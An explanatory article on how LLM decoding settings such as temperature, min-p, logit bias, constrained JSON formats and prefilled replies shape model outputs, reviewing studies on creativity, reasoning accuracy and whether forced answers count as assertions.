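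This applies to a single reply from a fixed text, and a longer conversation can be different. Suppose the sampler picks "No" at T = 1, and the model goes on to write three paragraphs of reasons for it. The network then processes a text that argues for "No", and its internal states, its stated confidence and the bets it would accept may all shift. At T = 0.5 the sampler would have been less likely to pick "No", so the temperature can help cause a change that all three accounts could count as a change of belief. Smolin and Wilder distinguish the beliefs of a model from those of an instance, meaning the model together with the text it is processing. Here only one instance changes, and a separate conversation in which the sampler picked "Yes" would be unaffected.

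## Temperature as a control for creativity or personality

Guides to language models often present temperature as a dial from factual to creative. Mistral's guide *Temperature* recommends very low values for mathematics, classification and healthcare, and high ones for brainstorming, slogans and novels. In its example, Mistral 7B is asked to name the best mythical creature in one word. At a temperature of 0, it always answers "Dragon". At 0.2, it can also start to write "Unicorn", while Pegasus and Phoenix rank a little lower.

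The example shows that temperature affects variety, but not that a unicorn is a more creative answer than a dragon, or that "Dragon" is a more accurate one. Renze and Guven's exam results, described earlier, don't support the factual half of the advice. Researchers have tested the creative half separately.

### Novelty and incoherence

Few people would call a string of random words a creative story, even though it is new. In *Is Temperature the Creativity Parameter of Large Language Models?*, Peeperkorn, Kouwenhoven and colleagues (2024) therefore measured four qualities separately: novelty, typicality (whether the text has the form of a story), cohesion (whether its sentences fit together) and coherence (whether a reader can follow it). They gave Llama 2-Chat 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, the prompt "Write a story." and sampled at seven temperatures from 0.001 to 2, with a top-k of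 50. Thirty-six people each rated five stories on five-point scales, using the story the model wrote with greedy decoding as the standard for novelty and typicality.

Raising the temperature by 1 increased the novelty rating by about 0.31 points and made stories harder to follow by about 0.24 points. Over the whole temperature range, that is roughly 0.6 points of novelty and 0.5 points of difficulty. Typicality and cohesion didn't change significantly. Peeperkorn and colleagues call the link with novelty weak and the link with incoherence moderate, because their statistical model explained 65% of the variation in coherence ratings but only 39% in novelty ratings. But those percentages include differences between readers, and the slope for incoherence is shallower than the slope for novelty. It seems safer to say that temperature had a small effect on both.

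They also used a computer to compare 100 stories per temperature with the greedy story. The wording differed a lot even at low temperatures, but the high-temperature stories were not much further from the greedy story in meaning than the others were. A higher temperature mostly made it quicker to find the variety that was already there. These results come from one prompt and one model that is now old, and the top-k of 50 removed many of the odd words that a high temperature would have let through.

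Later studies broadly agree that temperature can add only a limited amount of creativity. *Measuring LLM Novelty As The Frontier Of Original And High-Quality Output* (2025) measured novelty by combining the originality of a text's phrases with its quality, and tested a base model, OLMo-7B, at temperatures from 0.5 to 2. As the temperature increased, novelty first rose as rarer phrases appeared, then fell as quality dropped. The best temperature varied by task.

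Parupudi, Ponnada and Kaushal (2026), in *Before and After Temperature*, found a much stronger relationship in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They generated responses to 500 creative prompts at temperatures of 0.3, 0.8 and 1.5. A single measure of how temperature had reshaped the probabilities predicted how judges ranked the responses for creativity, with a rank correlation of 0.92 for two AI judges and 0.87 for human judges. So temperature can make a difference that judges notice, at least over a range that wide. The correlation alone doesn't show that higher temperatures make text more creative, because judges may also mark down incoherent text.

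Differences between models seem to persist when the temperature changes. *Do Semantic Distance Tests Actually Predict Creativity in LLMs?* (2026) tested many models on how far apart in meaning their chosen words were. The models ranked in much the same order at temperatures of 1, 1.5 and 2.

### Min-p and the dispute over it

If high temperatures work badly because they make text incoherent, a better way of discarding bad tokens might help. Nguyen, Baker and colleagues proposed one, min-p, in *Turning Up the Heat* (2024). The operator chooses a base between 0 and 1. At each step, the sampler multiplies the base by the probability of the most likely token and discards every token whose probability is below the result.

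One of their examples is a sentence about rainbows that breaks off after "dispersion of". At T = 1, "light" has a probability of 98.3%. At T = 3 it falls to 34.4%, with "sunlight" at 8.1% and "water" at 3.4%. A top-p of 0.9 keeps "water" and many less likely tokens. A min-p base of 0.1 sets the threshold at a tenth of the leading token's probability, here 3.44%, which keeps only "light" and "sunlight". In a fantasy story that breaks off after "The battle that ensued", the leading token has a probability of only 11.9% at T = 3, so the threshold drops to 1.19% and more tokens remain.

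The rule still becomes more permissive as the temperature rises. With a base of 0.1, a token at T = 1 must be at least a tenth as likely as the most likely token. At T = 3, it qualifies if it was at least a thousandth as likely at T = 1, because dividing the logits by 3 takes the cube root of every ratio between probabilities. *Min-k Sampling*, a later proposal, bases its cut-off on the shape of the logits, so temperature doesn't affect which tokens are kept.

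Nguyen and colleagues tested Mistral 7B on school mathematics problems. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Temperature | Top-p | Min-p |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 36.1 | 35.2 |
| 1 | 27.7 | 30.9 |
| 1.5 | 0.7 | 18.4 |
| 2 | 0.0 | 6.2 |
| 3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Min-p slows the collapse, but both samplers did best at the lowest temperature in the table. On a test of graduate-level science questions at T = 3, min-p scored 24.6% and top-p scored 0.5%. The questions have four options, so guessing would score 25%. Min-p apparently kept the model producing valid answers, but its score doesn't show that it preserved the model's knowledge.

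Nguyen and colleagues also asked people to rate stories by Llama 3 70B, and concluded that min-p was better in both quality and diversity. Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch (2025), in *Min-p, Max Exaggeration*, reanalysed the ratings and found that the original paper had left out a third of them, the scores for plain sampling without truncation. They compared min-p with plain sampling and with top-p, on quality and on diversity, at three temperatures. Min-p was significantly better in five of the twelve comparisons, and in only one after correcting for the number of tests.

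They also repeated the mathematics test on nine models, each with and without post-training, at 31 temperatures. Schaeffer (2025) reports in a blog post with the same title that the choice of sampler made little difference for 15 of these 18 versions once each sampler had the same amount of tuning, and that top-p did better for the other three. A rerun with a different prompt format favoured min-p for two models.

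In response, Nguyen and colleagues added the missing scores to their paper and ran a second human study, which they say reinforced their findings. Schaeffer and colleagues disagree. In the new data, they found that min-p beat the other samplers only at settings where it scored lower than it did at milder settings.

The dispute is partly about what to compare. Nguyen and colleagues compare samplers at the same temperature, since users often pick a temperature first, while Schaeffer and colleagues compare them at each sampler's best settings. Min-p probably does help someone who is committed to a temperature of 2, but the ratings in the first study show little benefit from choosing that temperature. With min-p at its high-diversity setting, readers scored the diversity of the stories at 7.7 out of 10 at T = 1, 8.0 at T = 2 and 7.7 at T = 3, and plain sampling at T = 1 also scored 7.7.

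### Why the control has weakened

Changing the temperature varies the output less in current assistants, because post-training concentrates probability on fewer answers. Thennal D K and Hatzel (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?*, collected 44 prompts from a Reddit forum for amateur fiction, along with stories by people and by ten models. A judge, usually a program, saw a reference story and two others written for the same prompt, and picked the one with the more similar narrative. For most of the larger models, the judge picked the story by the same model as the reference 80 to 90% of the time. When a person had written the reference, the judge picked another person's story over a model's only 31% of the time.

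They then varied temperature from 0.2 to 1 and top-p from 0.85 to 1 for three versions of OLMo 3 7B, taken from successive stages of post-training. For the version post-trained only on example replies, the rate at which the judge matched its stories fell from 99% to 77% as temperature rose. The other two had also been trained on preferences between replies, and temperature hardly affected them. Top-p had no consistent effect on any version. The judge in this part was a small model that agreed with people 77% of the time. The experiment didn't go above T = 1, so temperature may have a larger effect beyond that.

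*PRISM* (2026) also attributes lost variety to post-training data and the weights, not only to decoding. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, offer a more specific explanation, which is that the people who rate replies for training prefer familiar text. They examined 6,874 pairs of replies in which raters had judged both equally correct. Raters tended to find a reply more helpful if a base model gave it a higher probability. If this preference has strength α, and β measures how firmly training holds the model to its starting point, then the trained model's probability for a reply y is proportional to

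(base probability of y)^γ × exp(quality of y / β), where γ = 1 + α/β

Raters might judge three jokes equally good while the base model gives them probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%. With α = 0.5 and β = 0.1, γ is 6, and training changes the probabilities to 95.2%, 4.4% and 0.4%. The model then tells the first joke nearly every time.

*Verbalized Sampling* compares this sharpening to a change of temperature. But the sharpening acts on whole replies, like the power distribution that Karan and Du studied, while the operator's temperature acts on single tokens. If each joke were one token, a temperature of 6 would restore the original 50%, 30% and 20%. Real jokes have dozens of tokens, and at many of them only one choice makes sense. If the right token's logit is 20 above each of 50,000 others, its probability is 99.99% at T = 1 and about 0.06% at T = 6. Raising the temperature would therefore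 turn the text to nonsense long before it brought back the other jokes. At temperatures that keep text readable, it tends to vary the wording more than the idea. Some newer models replace temperature with an effort setting.

### Asking for variety in the prompt

Much of the lost variety is still in the weights, and a prompt can bring some of it out. When Zhang, Yu and colleagues asked a model five separate times for a joke about coffee, they got the same joke each time. When they asked for five responses with their probabilities, they got five different jokes. They argue that the model gives the most typical answer to each request, which is a particular joke when the request is for one joke and a varied set when the request is for a distribution.

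In creative writing, this prompt produced 1.6 to 2.1 times as much diversity as asking directly, and raised human evaluation scores by 25.7%. It also recovered 66.8% of the base model's diversity. An operator can get more unusual responses by asking for ones with a probability below some value. Neither method requires access to the logits or a change to the sampler.

*No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that asking for all the answers worked about as well as also asking for their probabilities, so the probabilities may not be what matters. With up to 100 answers to simple questions, GPT-4o scored 93% for coverage when asked for a plain list and 87% when also asked for probabilities. An eight-billion-parameter Llama model scored 92% and 94%, respectively.

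Thennal D K and Hatzel found prompting less effective. They showed each model all the earlier stories in its group and asked for one as different as possible, but the results were still much closer to other models' stories than to human ones. They judged the models against the variety among human writers, which is a harder standard to meet than improving on direct requests.

### Personality scores

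Researchers can give a model a personality questionnaire many times at several temperatures. The model rates each statement, such as "I enjoy helping people", from 1 (disagree) to 5 (agree). Both the average score and the scatter can change with temperature even when the network computes exactly the same logits, so a change in scores does not by itself show that the setting changed the model's personality.

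In an invented example, a network responds to each of two statements with a number from 1 to 5. For a statement about being helpful, the probabilities of the five answers, in order, are 0.01, 0.04, 0.10, 0.25 and 0.60. For a statement about being talkative, they are 0.04, 0.16, 0.60, 0.16 and 0.04. The scatter in the table is the standard deviation.

| Setting | Helpful: average | Helpful: scatter | Talkative: average | Talkative: scatter |
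|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 5.00 | 0 | 3.00 | 0 |
| T = 0.5 | 4.80 | 0.48 | 3.00 | 0.39 |
| T = 1 | 4.39 | 0.89 | 3.00 | 0.80 |
| T = 2 | 3.87 | 1.21 | 3.00 | 1.10 |

As temperature rises, both scores become more scattered. The talkative score keeps the same average, but the helpful score's average falls because an answer of 5 can only move down. At very high temperatures all five answers are about equally likely, so every average approaches 3. An assistant that scores high on friendliness and low on anxiety would then seem, from its scores, to become less friendly and more anxious.

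If a person's answers to the same question swung between 1 and 5 within a few minutes, they would seem to have no settled trait rather than a new one. A questionnaire with one-number answers therefore can't show that temperature changed a disposition in the network, because every row of the table comes from the same logits. Longer replies could show more. In the earlier test by Trhlik and colleagues, which is the closest evidence, temperature had little effect on a model's opinions.

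Product labels can also make it hard to tell what a setting does. In 2023, Microsoft's Bing Chat let users choose between modes called Creative, Balanced and Precise, which sound like temperature settings. A user who found one mode chattier than another couldn't tell from the replies whether Microsoft had changed the temperature, the prompt or the model, since any of these can produce that kind of difference.

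### Whether a system can tell its own temperature

In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, Comșa and Shanahan (2025) asked Google's Gemini Pro 1.0 to estimate its own temperature. It usually replied, wrongly, that it didn't have one. They then asked it to write a short sentence about elephants and to judge from the sentence whether its temperature was high or low. At 0.5 it wrote "Elephants are the largest land animals on Earth" and answered "LOW". At 1.5 it wrote "Relentless hordes stampeded across flood plains for love hidden in quivering scents" and answered "HIGH". The answers weren't always right, and Comșa and Shanahan didn't measure how often they were, because they were trying to clarify a concept.

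In an informal experiment described on a web forum, GPT-4 wrote 200 stories at random temperatures between 0.5 and 1.5 and then guessed the temperature of each. Its guesses had a correlation of about 0.62 with the true temperatures. When any two stories were compared, the one written at the higher temperature had the higher guess 73% of the time, and 83% of the time if the temperatures differed by more than 0.3. The experimenter avoided temperatures below 0.5, where the stories were nearly identical, and above 1.5, where they often turned into gibberish.

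Comșa and Shanahan count a self-report as introspective if it accurately describes an internal state and that state helped to cause the report. Gemini's account of how it wrote a poem fails this test because it included reading the poem aloud several times. The elephant judgement passes, in their view, because the temperature affected the sentence and the sentence affected the judgement. They call this a minimal form of introspection and presume that no conscious experience accompanies it.

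However, another model or a person could make the same guess by reading the elephant sentence. Comșa and Shanahan accept this because they follow accounts on which people learn about their own minds in much the same way as they learn about other people's. But in the GPT-4 experiment, the model made all its guesses at a temperature of 1, so a correct guess described the setting of an earlier request, not the one it was running under. A researcher could test this further by inserting a sentence sampled at 1.5 into the conversation of a system running at 0.5. If the system relied on the text, it would answer "HIGH" and be wrong about its own temperature.

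Even if a model could reliably report its temperature, that wouldn't show that the temperature is part of the system. A passenger who notices that their handwriting is shaky can infer that the train is moving, but the train isn't part of the passenger. Comșa and Shanahan count temperature as internal because they use "internal" broadly, for processes hidden from the user. Their conclusion that the report is introspective depends on that definition, so it can't be evidence that temperature is internal. A model's failure to report its temperature wouldn't support the view that the system is only the network either, since people can't report most of what happens in their own brains.

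## Logit bias, banned tokens and required formats

Temperature and top-p treat tokens according to how likely they are, so an operator can't use them to target a particular word. An operator can do that with a logit bias, which makes a chosen token more or less likely, or with a required format, which blocks every token that would break the format.

### Raising, lowering and banning a token

A logit bias adds a number b_i to the logit of token i before the softmax:

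p_i ∝ exp(z_i + b_i)

Adding a bias b to a token's logit multiplies its odds against every other token by e^b, so a bias of +2 multiplies them by about 7.4. A ban is a bias of minus infinity, or in practice a very large negative number.

Suppose a customer asks whether an order qualifies for a refund, and the network gives "yes" a probability of 0.2, "no" 0.3 and "unsure" 0.5:

| Setting | Yes | No | Unsure |
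|---|---|---|---|
| No bias | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Ban on "unsure" | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0 |
| Bias of +2 on "yes" | 0.65 | 0.13 | 0.22 |

A bias can change which token is most likely, whereas temperature never does. With greedy decoding, this assistant would answer "unsure" with no bias, "no" with the ban and "yes" with the bias. Somebody who knows the size of the bias can subtract it to recover the original probabilities. After a ban, the ratio of "yes" to "no" is still 2 to 3, but nobody can tell from the new probabilities that "unsure" was originally the most likely answer.

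Both settings are crude in free text. They act on tokens, not meanings, so an assistant that can't write "unsure" may write "not sure", or build the same word from "un" and "sure". They also normally apply at every step, so a ban on "no" also blocks "no problem". An operator who has the weights could write a fixed bias or ban into the last layer, as described earlier, but a required format needs a list of banned tokens that changes as the text grows.

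### How software enforces a format

Operators often need replies that another program can read. A common choice is JSON, a text format made of named fields and their values, such as {"refund": "yes"}. The operator supplies a schema, which lists the fields and the values each may take, and the software turns it into a grammar, a set of rules that defines every valid text. Constrained decoding then works like this:

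1. A parser works out where the text so far stands in the grammar, for example just after the colon that follows "refund".
2. It lists the tokens that could come next and still leave some way of completing a valid text.
3. The software masks all the other tokens, which means setting their logits to minus infinity for this step only.
4. The softmax rescales the remaining probabilities, and the sampler picks a token.
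5. The parser moves to the new position in the grammar, and the process repeats until the text is complete.

A format constraint can apply to only part of a reply. Red Hat (2025) describes a feature of vLLM, a program for running language models, that lets a model write freely, switch to a strict format for one passage, and then write freely again.

### Why masking changes the probabilities

Constrained decoding removes invalid texts, but it usually also changes the relative probabilities of the valid ones, because the parser checks only whether a valid ending exists, not how likely the network is to write one.

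Suppose the first token is A with probability 0.9 or B with probability 0.1. After A, the network produces a valid ending only 1% of the time, and after B it always does. Both tokens can lead to a valid text, so the mask allows both, and the software returns a text starting with A 90% of the time. But if the network generated texts without the mask and the operator discarded the invalid ones, each attempt would produce a valid A text with probability 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009 and a valid B text with probability 0.1. A texts would then make up 0.009/0.109, or about 8%, of the texts kept.

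Park, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Grammar-Aligned Decoding*, found the same effect in a real model. They prompted Mixtral 8×7B for a string of 0s and 1s ending in 1, and about 90% of its outputs did. They then imposed a grammar that allows only 00000 and the five-digit strings starting with 1. The model was about equally likely to begin with either digit. Whenever it began with 0, the mask forced four more 0s, and the share of strings ending in 1 fell to 30%. The grammar still allowed plenty of strings ending in 1, so the failure came from applying the mask one token at a time.

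To get the intended distribution, the sampler would have to weight each token like this:

corrected probability ∝ p(token) × c(token)

Here c is the chance that the network, writing freely after that token, would finish with a valid text. Masking in effect replaces c with 1 for every token that has any valid ending. Nie, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Future Validity is the Missing Statistic*, prove that masking is exact only when c is the same for every allowed token. They also prove that, for general grammars, computing c exactly is at least as hard as a class of counting problems that nobody knows how to solve efficiently.

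The error can be large even for simple formats. Nie and colleagues tested JSON formats with only 3 to 24 valid texts on Qwen3-8B. The gap between masking and the corrected distribution ranged from 0.17 to 0.68, where 0 means identical distributions and 1 means no overlap. With so few valid texts, they could compute c and remove the gap, but a typical schema allows far too many texts for that.

### Methods that come closer

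The simplest exact method is to let the network generate text without constraints and keep only the valid outputs, but this can take a very long time. In *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy*, Anaya Gonzalez, Vaidya and colleagues (2025) asked Llama 3.1 8B Instruct for test files that had to follow a strict grammar, and 2 of 500 attempts were valid.

Park and colleagues proposed ASAp, a method that learns from its own samples. It starts with ordinary masking. After each sample, it adds up the probability that the mask removed and lowers its estimate of c for the openings it has visited, so later samples are less likely to use openings that rarely lead to valid output. In the example above, it would learn to pick A less often. The estimates eventually approach the true values, but on some tasks they had barely improved after 2,000 samples. *Approximately Aligned Decoding*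 (2024) explains that ASAp has to discover each kind of error before it can correct for it, which is slow when there are many kinds.

A distribution closer to the network's own didn't always give better answers. On one programming problem, ASAp produced a correct solution in 1,588 of 2,000 samples, while masking did so in 12. On another, ASAp did so in 69 and masking in 363. Park and colleagues expect their method to help when the network has learned how to solve the task. That seems right, since matching the network's distribution more closely doesn't help if that distribution is poor.

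Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues got closer to the target in far fewer steps. Like power sampling, their program repeatedly rewrites a text, but it keeps the mask on and aims for the network's own probabilities instead of sharpened ones. After ten rounds, the measured gap from the target was 2.1 to 5.1 times smaller than with plain masking, depending on how the program chose where to start rewriting, and 4.0 to 8.7 times smaller than with ASAp. When they used the texts to test a database program, those from the best variant exercised 33.7% of the database program's code branches, compared with 28.3% for plain masking. A third approach keeps a population of partial texts and resamples from it during generation. According to *TreeCoder* (Princis et al., 2025), all three approaches converge on the correct distribution and differ mainly in speed and memory use.

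### Whether required formats harm reasoning

A required format may distort the model's probabilities and may also make the model reason less well.

*Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2024) reported large drops in accuracy when models had to answer in a set format. On school mathematics problems, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 76.0% in plain text and 49.3% when the prompt specified a JSON schema, and Llama 3 8B fell from 75.1% to 48.9%. These drops came from instructions in the prompt, without any masking. JSON mode, a setting meant to guarantee valid JSON, often did even worse on reasoning tasks. On a task that asked for the last letters of several words, GPT-3.5 Turbo put the answer field before the reasoning field in every JSON-mode reply, so the reasoning came too late to help. But JSON mode improved results on some classification tasks, possibly because it kept the model to the permitted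 categories.

In *Say What You Mean*, Kurt, who works for .txt, a company that sells structured-generation software, blamed the prompts. One of the JSON-mode prompts included the words "must use the tool" but didn't name a tool, mention JSON or list the fields. When Kurt reran the three reasoning tasks on Llama 3 8B Instruct with better prompts, structure raised the scores slightly on all of them, from 77% to 78%, 73% to 77% and 41% to 44%. The criticism of the prompts is convincing, but the gains are weak evidence that structure helps, because the largest, four points on the 150-question last-letter test, amounts to six questions.

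In *The Format Tax*, Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) ran the same prompts with and without masking to separate the effect of requesting a format from the effect of masking. Across six open-weight models and four formats, asking for a format in the prompt lowered accuracy by 3.9 points on average, and masking lowered it by a further 1.6. Most of the loss therefore came from the request, not the sampler. Three newer commercial models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, lost little or no accuracy when the prompt asked for a format and no masking was applied.

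Masking can reduce accuracy, though. With an XML grammar enforced, GPT-5.4 nano's accuracy on mathematics fell by 59 points, compared with about 3 when the prompt only asked for XML. The model filled the answer field with placeholders such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints" instead of working out the problem. It had no such trouble with JSON, and its predecessor handled the same XML grammar. Lee and colleagues also mention a 2025 result in which masking improved accuracy at translating sentences into logic, because it prevented malformed output.

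Fan (2026) argues in *Capacity, Not Format* that formats do harm when a model is already near its limits. On 100 hard mathematics problems, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored about 89% with or without JSON, while Claude Haiku 4.5 fell from 88.7% to 52.5%. Lee and colleagues found that JSON did Haiku 4.5 no harm, but Fan's schema required much more than theirs, including a restatement of the problem, the known values and a check of every step. Fan attributes most of Haiku's loss to replies that hit the length limit. Even Claude Opus 4.7 fell from 96.2% to 91.0% on competition problems, a difference of only seven answers out of 133.

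Fan also compared several kinds of requirement on GPT-4o mini:

| Requirement | Accuracy | Length in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Free reasoning | 60% | 752 |
| Any valid JSON | 51% | 436 |
| Detailed schema, in the prompt only | 34% | 852 |
| Forced function call | 10% | 328 |

A function call is a structured request that the operator's software carries out, such as looking up an order. When Fan forced one, the model wrote only the values for the call, so it couldn't work out the answer in writing first. The difference between letting the model reason freely and requiring only that its output be valid JSON was small enough to be chance.

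The studies mostly agree that the remedy is to let the model reason first and put its answer in the required format afterwards. In Lee and colleagues' tests, a free answer followed by a separate reformatting step significantly beat direct formatting in 42 of 72 comparisons and did worse in 2. In Fan's tests, it recovered about 80% of Haiku's loss and 87% of GPT-4o mini's. Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Before Constraining*, combine both steps in a single reply by switching the mask on only after the model writes a trigger token.

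The most important factor is how much useful reasoning the model can write before it gives an answer, so "formats harm reasoning" is too broad a conclusion. A shop that puts the "refund" field before the "reasons" field may therefore get a different decision from the same network than if it reversed them, even though both orders allow either "yes" or "no".

### Whether a forced answer is an assertion

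Suppose the shop's schema has one field that accepts only "yes" or "no", and the network's probabilities are the ones in the first table. The sampler picks "no", and the website tells the customer that the order doesn't qualify. Without the schema, the most likely reply would have been "unsure". Even if software can assert things, it is doubtful that this system has asserted that the order doesn't qualify.

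The assistant is like a person filling in a form that has only a "yes" box and a "no" box. Anyone who can see the form knows that a tick in the "no" box may mean only that "no" seemed closer than "yes". In that sense the assistant's answer is accurate, because the network gave "no" a higher probability than "yes", by 3 to 2. But the customer sees a plain statement and not the form. The shop has turned a comparison into a claim by leaving out "unsure" and not telling the customer. Unlike the assistant, the person could also leave both boxes blank or write "don't know" in the margin.

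How much the mask changes depends on the prompt. If the prompt explains that only "yes" and "no" are available, the network may put nearly all its probability on those two words, leaving the mask almost nothing to remove. That is more like a person who accepts the terms of the question. If the prompt doesn't mention the restriction, the mask alone limits the answer to those words.

Censorship is a better comparison for a ban on particular words. A censor can usually delete swear words without changing an author's claims, but deleting "not" or "unless" attributes new claims to the author. A required format can do this too. Suppose A in the earlier example is "Yes", B is "No", and the format accepts only a full stop after either. After "Yes", the network would nearly always add a condition, such as ", if you return it within 30 days". The mask blocks the comma, so 90% of customers read an unconditional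 "Yes." Without the mask, the assistant would have given that reply less than 1% of the time.

The corrected distribution wouldn't help these customers. It returns "No." 92% of the time, because the network usually writes "No." on the rare occasions when its free reply fits the format. Neither method can produce the conditional yes that the network gives in 89% of free replies. The methods of Park and later researchers correct the probabilities of the permitted texts, which doesn't help when the format excludes the right answer.

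In the most extreme case, the operator dictates the statement. If a field accepts only "no", the customer reads "no" whatever the network computes. The statement is the operator's, just as a script that an employee reads out is the company's statement and not the employee's opinion. A large enough bias has the same effect without looking like dictation. For example, a bias of +20 on "yes" multiplies its odds by about 485 million.

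BoundaryML, a software company, gives the example of a program that asks a model to extract data from photographs of receipts, and a user who uploads a picture of an elephant. A model that can write freely can point out that the picture doesn't show a receipt. If the schema requires a shop, a date and a total, every valid reply implies that the picture does show one. The operator hasn't chosen the total, which the network's scores determine, but the reply as a whole makes a claim that the network might never produce if it could write freely.

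The network's scores can determine the tokens without the output being the system's own statement, as with "Yes" in the returns example and the total in the elephant example. A constraint selects among the system's own statements if the system would fairly often express the same content without it and the answer still changes when the network's scores change. The elephant's receipt and the unconditional "Yes." fail the first condition, and the one-value field fails the second.

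An operator can test the first condition by running the assistant many times without the constraint and counting how many replies express the same content, in any wording or format. The two-box answer is a borderline case, since "no" accounts for 30% of the unconstrained replies. Adding "unsure" to the schema would settle the case with almost no effort.

The second condition also comes in degrees. With a bias of +2 on "yes", the answer still depends on the network, since "no" remains more likely if its original logit is more than 2 higher. A speaker under pressure to agree is in a similar position. The reply is still partly the speaker's own, but a listener who knows about the pressure should give it less weight.

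The comparison with a censored author or a hostage is limited, because those people know that the published words differ from their own views. The network continues from forced text as it would from any other text, so the constraint can also shape statements it doesn't cover, such as a reason given after the unconditional "Yes."

### Prefilled replies, forced tools and the controls that remain

Operators have also used a simpler method, which is to write the beginning of the reply themselves. The request ends with a partial reply marked as the model's own, and the network continues from there. An operator who wants JSON might supply the opening brace, and one who wants a refusal might supply "Unfortunately, this order doesn't qualify because". The network then writes reasons for a conclusion the operator chose, and nothing shows the customer who wrote which part. This is more misleading than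 a form with one box, because the reasons make the conclusion look like the assistant's own judgement.

Some recent models no longer accept a partly written reply for the model to continue. Google's developer guide says that Gemini 3.6 Flash and all later Gemini models return an error if a request ends with one. The guide recommends written instructions or structured outputs, Google's name for replies that follow a schema. It also says that Google is retiring the temperature, top-p and top-k settings.

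Anthropic has removed the operator's ability to force Claude Opus 5.5 to use a tool. According to *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5*, the model returns an error if an operator tries to require either a particular tool or any of those available. The operator can still offer tools, forbid them, or explain in the prompt when to use one. Forced tool use suits this model badly because its reasoning can't be switched off, and Fan's result for GPT-4o mini shows how much accuracy a model can lose when it has to call a tool without reasoning first.

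Like Gemini 3.6 Flash, Claude Opus 5.5 still supports structured outputs. It also has a strict setting that makes any tool call it chooses to make follow the operator's schema. Operators of both models have lost some ways to dictate how a reply begins or whether the model acts, but they still decide which answers a form accepts. Where the provider allows a field with only one permitted value, operators can use it to put their words into the reply about as effectively as they could with a prefilled opening. However, Claude Opus 5.5 reasons before it fills in the form, so it may conclude "unsure" in its reasoning even when the form doesn't allow that answer.

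## Models trained and served at settings the developer fixes

Operators also can no longer set the temperature on many of the newest commercial models. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic let operators choose it for years, but now fix it for their leading reasoning models. The way developers train these models is probably part of the reason.

### Why training ties a model to a temperature

Reinforcement learning trains a model on text that the model itself has written, so it needs a sampler. For mathematics problems, a common version works like this:

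1. The program has the model write a group of attempts at one problem, say 16, at a chosen temperature.
2. A checker gives each attempt a reward, 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.
3. The program subtracts the group's average reward. If 4 of the 16 attempts are right, the average is 0.25, so each right attempt scores 0.75 and each wrong one −0.25.
4. The program adjusts the weights so that the tokens in right attempts become more probable and those in wrong attempts less probable.

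"Probable" in the last step means probable under the sampler that wrote the attempts. If a token had probability p at temperature T, and its attempt scored A, the push on that token's logit is proportional to

A × (1 − p) / T

The temperature enters twice, once as T and once through p. Over many attempts, these pushes tend to raise the average reward:

J(θ, T) = Σ_x p_θ,T(x) × R(x)

Here x ranges over all possible replies, R(x) is the reward for reply x, and p_θ,T(x) is the probability that a network with weights θ produces x at temperature T. Training changes only θ, but the quantity it improves depends on both the network and the sampler.

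Training at one temperature for use at another would need a correction, because temperature changes how often each token is sampled. If the only two tokens have logits of 2 and 0, the second has a probability of 3.4% at T = 0.6 and 11.9% at T = 1. Training that sampled attempts at 0.6 to improve replies at 1 would have to count each appearance of the second token about three and a half times, to make up for its being sampled less often at 0.6.

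No such correction can make up for the tokens that top-p excludes during training. If the sampler discards a token, no attempt contains it at that point, so training never tests whether it leads to a right answer. An operator who later turns top-p off lets the sampler pick these untested tokens.

The specific temperature value has no special importance, since a developer can fold it into the last layer, as described earlier. Training ties a model to how sharp its distribution was at the time.

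### Serving at a different temperature

Reinforcement learning can reward habits that depend on fairly improbable tokens. One example is writing "Wait" and checking the last step, which the trained model in Zhang and Lu's study did far more often than the original. In an invented case, a model trained at T = 1 reaches 20 points in each answer where it can write "Wait" with probability 0.1 or carry on with probability 0.9. If the odds are the same at every point, changing only the temperature has these effects:

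| Temperature | Chance of "Wait" at each point | Average number per answer | Answers with none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (greedy) | 0% | 0 | 100% |
| 0.5 | 1.2% | 0.24 | 78% |
| 0.6 | 2.5% | 0.5 | 60% |
| 1 | 10% | 2 | 12% |
| 2 | 25% | 5 | 0.3% |

Training rewarded answers in which the model checked its work about twice. With the same weights, most answers at temperature 0.5 contain no checks. At temperature 2, the model interrupts itself to check five times per answer, which training would have discouraged if the extra checks led to mistakes.

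The same arithmetic helps to explain looping. Suppose a model is repeating a 20-token passage, and at one point in each pass it has a 10% chance of writing something else at T = 1. On average, it takes 10 passes to leave the loop. At T = 0.5 it takes 82 passes, and at T = 0.3 about 1,500, or some 30,000 tokens. With greedy decoding it never leaves. Real loops can last longer, because each repetition tends to make the next one more probable.

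The experiments described earlier suggest that departing from the recommended settings can lower a model's scores, but only moderately. Most of the models in the AutoDeco tests scored a few points lower with greedy decoding, while two small Qwen3 models did better at a temperature of 1 than at their recommended 0.6. So a recommended value isn't always the best one for a given test, and a moderate departure from it doesn't necessarily make a model perform badly. None of these comparisons isolates the effect of training, though, since greedy decoding can also do badly for reasons that apply to any model.

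### How the choice passed to developers

OpenAI's first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, came out in September 2024 and ran only at a temperature and top-p of 1. The other two companies began fixing these settings later. The table gives the result of requesting a temperature of 0.3.

| Model | Release | A request for 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | September 2024 | Not allowed |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | Allowed only with reasoning off |
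| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | Allowed if the request doesn't also set top-p |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | Allowed, but Google advises against it |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | April 2026 | Returns an error |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | July 2026 | Has no effect |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2026 | Not supported |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | Returns an error |

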